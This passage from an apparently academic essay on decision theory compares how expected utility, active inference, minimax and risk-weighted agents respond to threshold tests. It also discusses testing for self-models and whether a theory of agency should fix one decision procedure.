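An experimenter who controls the payoffs and probabilities can learn more. If the agent cannot look into the box, the experimenter can raise the safe payment from 0 and record the amount at which the agent starts to take it. The experimenter then repeats this three times, once with a 0.9 probability of a prize, once with all the original payoffs multiplied by 10, and once with 10 added to every original payoff, so that the box pays 20 or 10.

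| Rule | Original box | Prize at 0.9 | Payoffs ×10 | Payoffs +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 9 | 50 | 15 |
| Expected free energy | 5.69 | 9.33 | 50.69 | 15.69 |
| Minimax loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Expected utility, $u=\sqrt{\text{payoff}}$ | 2.5 | 8.1 | 25 | 14.57 |
| Buchak's rule, $r(P)=P^2$ | 2.5 | 8.1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Expected utility plus 0.69 for the fun of opening | 5.69 | 9.69 | 50.69 | 15.69 |

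The three main rules give different thresholds for the original box. An expected utility maximiser switches at 5 and an active inference agent at about 5.69, while a minimax agent takes any payment above 0. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 lowers the active inference agent's threshold from 56.9 to 50.7 per cent of the prize, but leaves the others at 50 and 0 per cent.

Some rules need a different change to the test to separate them. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it matches expected utility only until the probability changes. The square-root agent and Buchak's agent match as long as an empty box pays nothing, but adding 10 to every payoff separates them. The agent that enjoys opening boxes differs from the active inference agent only when the prize is nearly certain, because opening the box then provides just 0.33 nats of information but is as enjoyable as before. An agent whose utility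 included the information it gained would match the active inference agent in every column, and no version of the test could tell them apart.

Each threshold gives the experimenter one equation that connects the agent's beliefs, its utilities and its rule. A threshold of 2.5 could come from either of the agents in the table, or from an ordinary expected utility maximiser that thinks the chance of a prize is 1/4. Richens and Everitt's method for extracting a causal model solves such equations for the agent's beliefs, taking its utilities and its rule as given. To find the rule instead, the experimenter has to assume the following:

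- The agent prefers larger payoffs. Without this assumption, the agent that is terrible at losing money would pass for a maximiser.
- Its utility depends on the payoff in a known way. For active inference, the goal distribution must cover observations, and one unit of payoff must be worth one nat.
- It believes the stated probability, and knows that opening one box teaches it nothing about the next.
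- It uses the same rule in every version of the test.

Real choices are also noisy. Suppose both agents choose each act with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score. With a payment of 5.3, the active inference agent opens the box 60 per cent of the time and the expected utility maximiser 43 per cent. About 90 choices would then be enough to tell them apart, with a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other.

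### Testing for a self-model

A self-model does not affect these thresholds, because the agent has no later choice to predict. The experimenter can test for one by letting the agent pay 1 to look and varying its reliability. If the agent follows through with probability $f$ and the safe payment is $s$, looking is worth

$$f\left(5+\frac{s}{2}\right)-1.$$

With a payment of 4, this gives the earlier threshold of 6/7 for an agent that accounts for its own lapses. An agent that assumes it will always follow through looks first, no matter how unreliable it is.

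An agent might stop looking because looking had brought low rewards in the past. To rule this out, the experimenter can set the agent's reliability at 0.83, let it learn its own record while the payment is 4, and then raise the payment to 5. Looking is now worth 5.2, so an agent that uses a self-model should start to look at once. An agent that relied on past rewards would need to try looking again before it changed its behaviour.

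The lapses must come from the agent's own decision process, because a decoupled agent could learn about an unreliable button as a fact about its environment. For a software agent, the experimenter could add random errors to its later choices. Even then, the agent might represent its lapses as bad luck in the world, so a positive result shows that it uses information about its own reliability but not how it stores that information. A negative result is also inconclusive. The best-response agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have a self-model but don't use it when they plan, so they would look first however reliable they were.

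### Should a theory fix the procedure?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports an argument for building one procedure into a general theory of agency:

1. A theory of agency should enable us to infer agents' goals from their behaviour.
2. This is impossible without an assumption about how agents get from goals to acts.
3. Neither behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can supply the assumption.
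4. So the theory has to supply it, by fixing a decision procedure.

The first premise expresses an aim that not every theorist shares. The selection theorems assume a goal and derive what else a competent agent must have. Someone who only wants to predict an agent in familiar conditions doesn't need to know its goal either, since every compatible pair gives the same predictions there. The premise is much more plausible for people who want to assist an agent, or to know what an AI system would do with more power.

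The second premise follows from the proof that every reward function fits every policy. The third is right about behaviour, but there are other sources of evidence. A programmer who wrote a maxmin planner knows which rule it follows, and researchers can examine the internal activity of trained systems. In another experiment in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a classifier used the internal activity of a language model, Llama 2, to tell whether further training had scored the model on a single word fragment per text or on all of them. It could do so even for a set of texts it had not seen. This is evidence about how the model learned, not yet about how it chooses, but behaviour alone might not provide it.

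The argument is weakest at the step to its conclusion. We need an assumption about an agent to infer its goals, but that assumption can differ between a bee, a bank and a chess program. Armstrong and Mindermann do not recommend a universal rule. They think people can judge one another's goals because people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and they hope to find the weakest assumptions needed to infer goals. They also warn that a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

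The opposing argument starts from the translations:

1. With suitable goals and beliefs, each procedure can reproduce the behaviour of the others.
2. A theory should leave open whatever no observation could settle.
3. So the theory should not fix a procedure.

The first premise holds only if the agent's goals and beliefs are unrestricted. Under the assumptions of the threshold test, the rules make different predictions, so an experiment can show which one an agent follows. A defender of a fixed procedure can add that even an arbitrary choice of procedure is useful because, like a choice of units, it lets theorists combine their results.

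But assuming a fixed procedure is harmless only while the assumption predicts nothing. Once a theorist limits the utility functions enough to make predictions, "all agents maximise expected utility" becomes a factual claim about people, firms and machines, and some of them may belong in another row of the table. That possibility is a better reason to leave the procedure open than the translations are. Evidence that very different agents have similar thresholds could overcome it.

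In some situations, a theorist does not need to choose between the procedures. If the outcome of every act is certain and there is nothing to learn, all the rules in the table pick the best outcome, provided the agent gets no pleasure from the act itself. If the stakes are high, the value that active inference places on information hardly matters. With a prize of 10,000, for example, the agent switches at 5,000.69 instead of 5,000. If nothing in the environment resembles the agent, an embedded agent that computes a best response makes the same choice as a decoupled one.

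An observer can safely predict that an agent will choose an act that is better in every state of the world only if the agent's act is no evidence about the state. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, defecting is better whatever the twin does, but an evidential agent still cooperates because its own choice is evidence of the twin's. An observer who doesn't know how the agent represents itself may be unable to check whether the act is evidence about the state.
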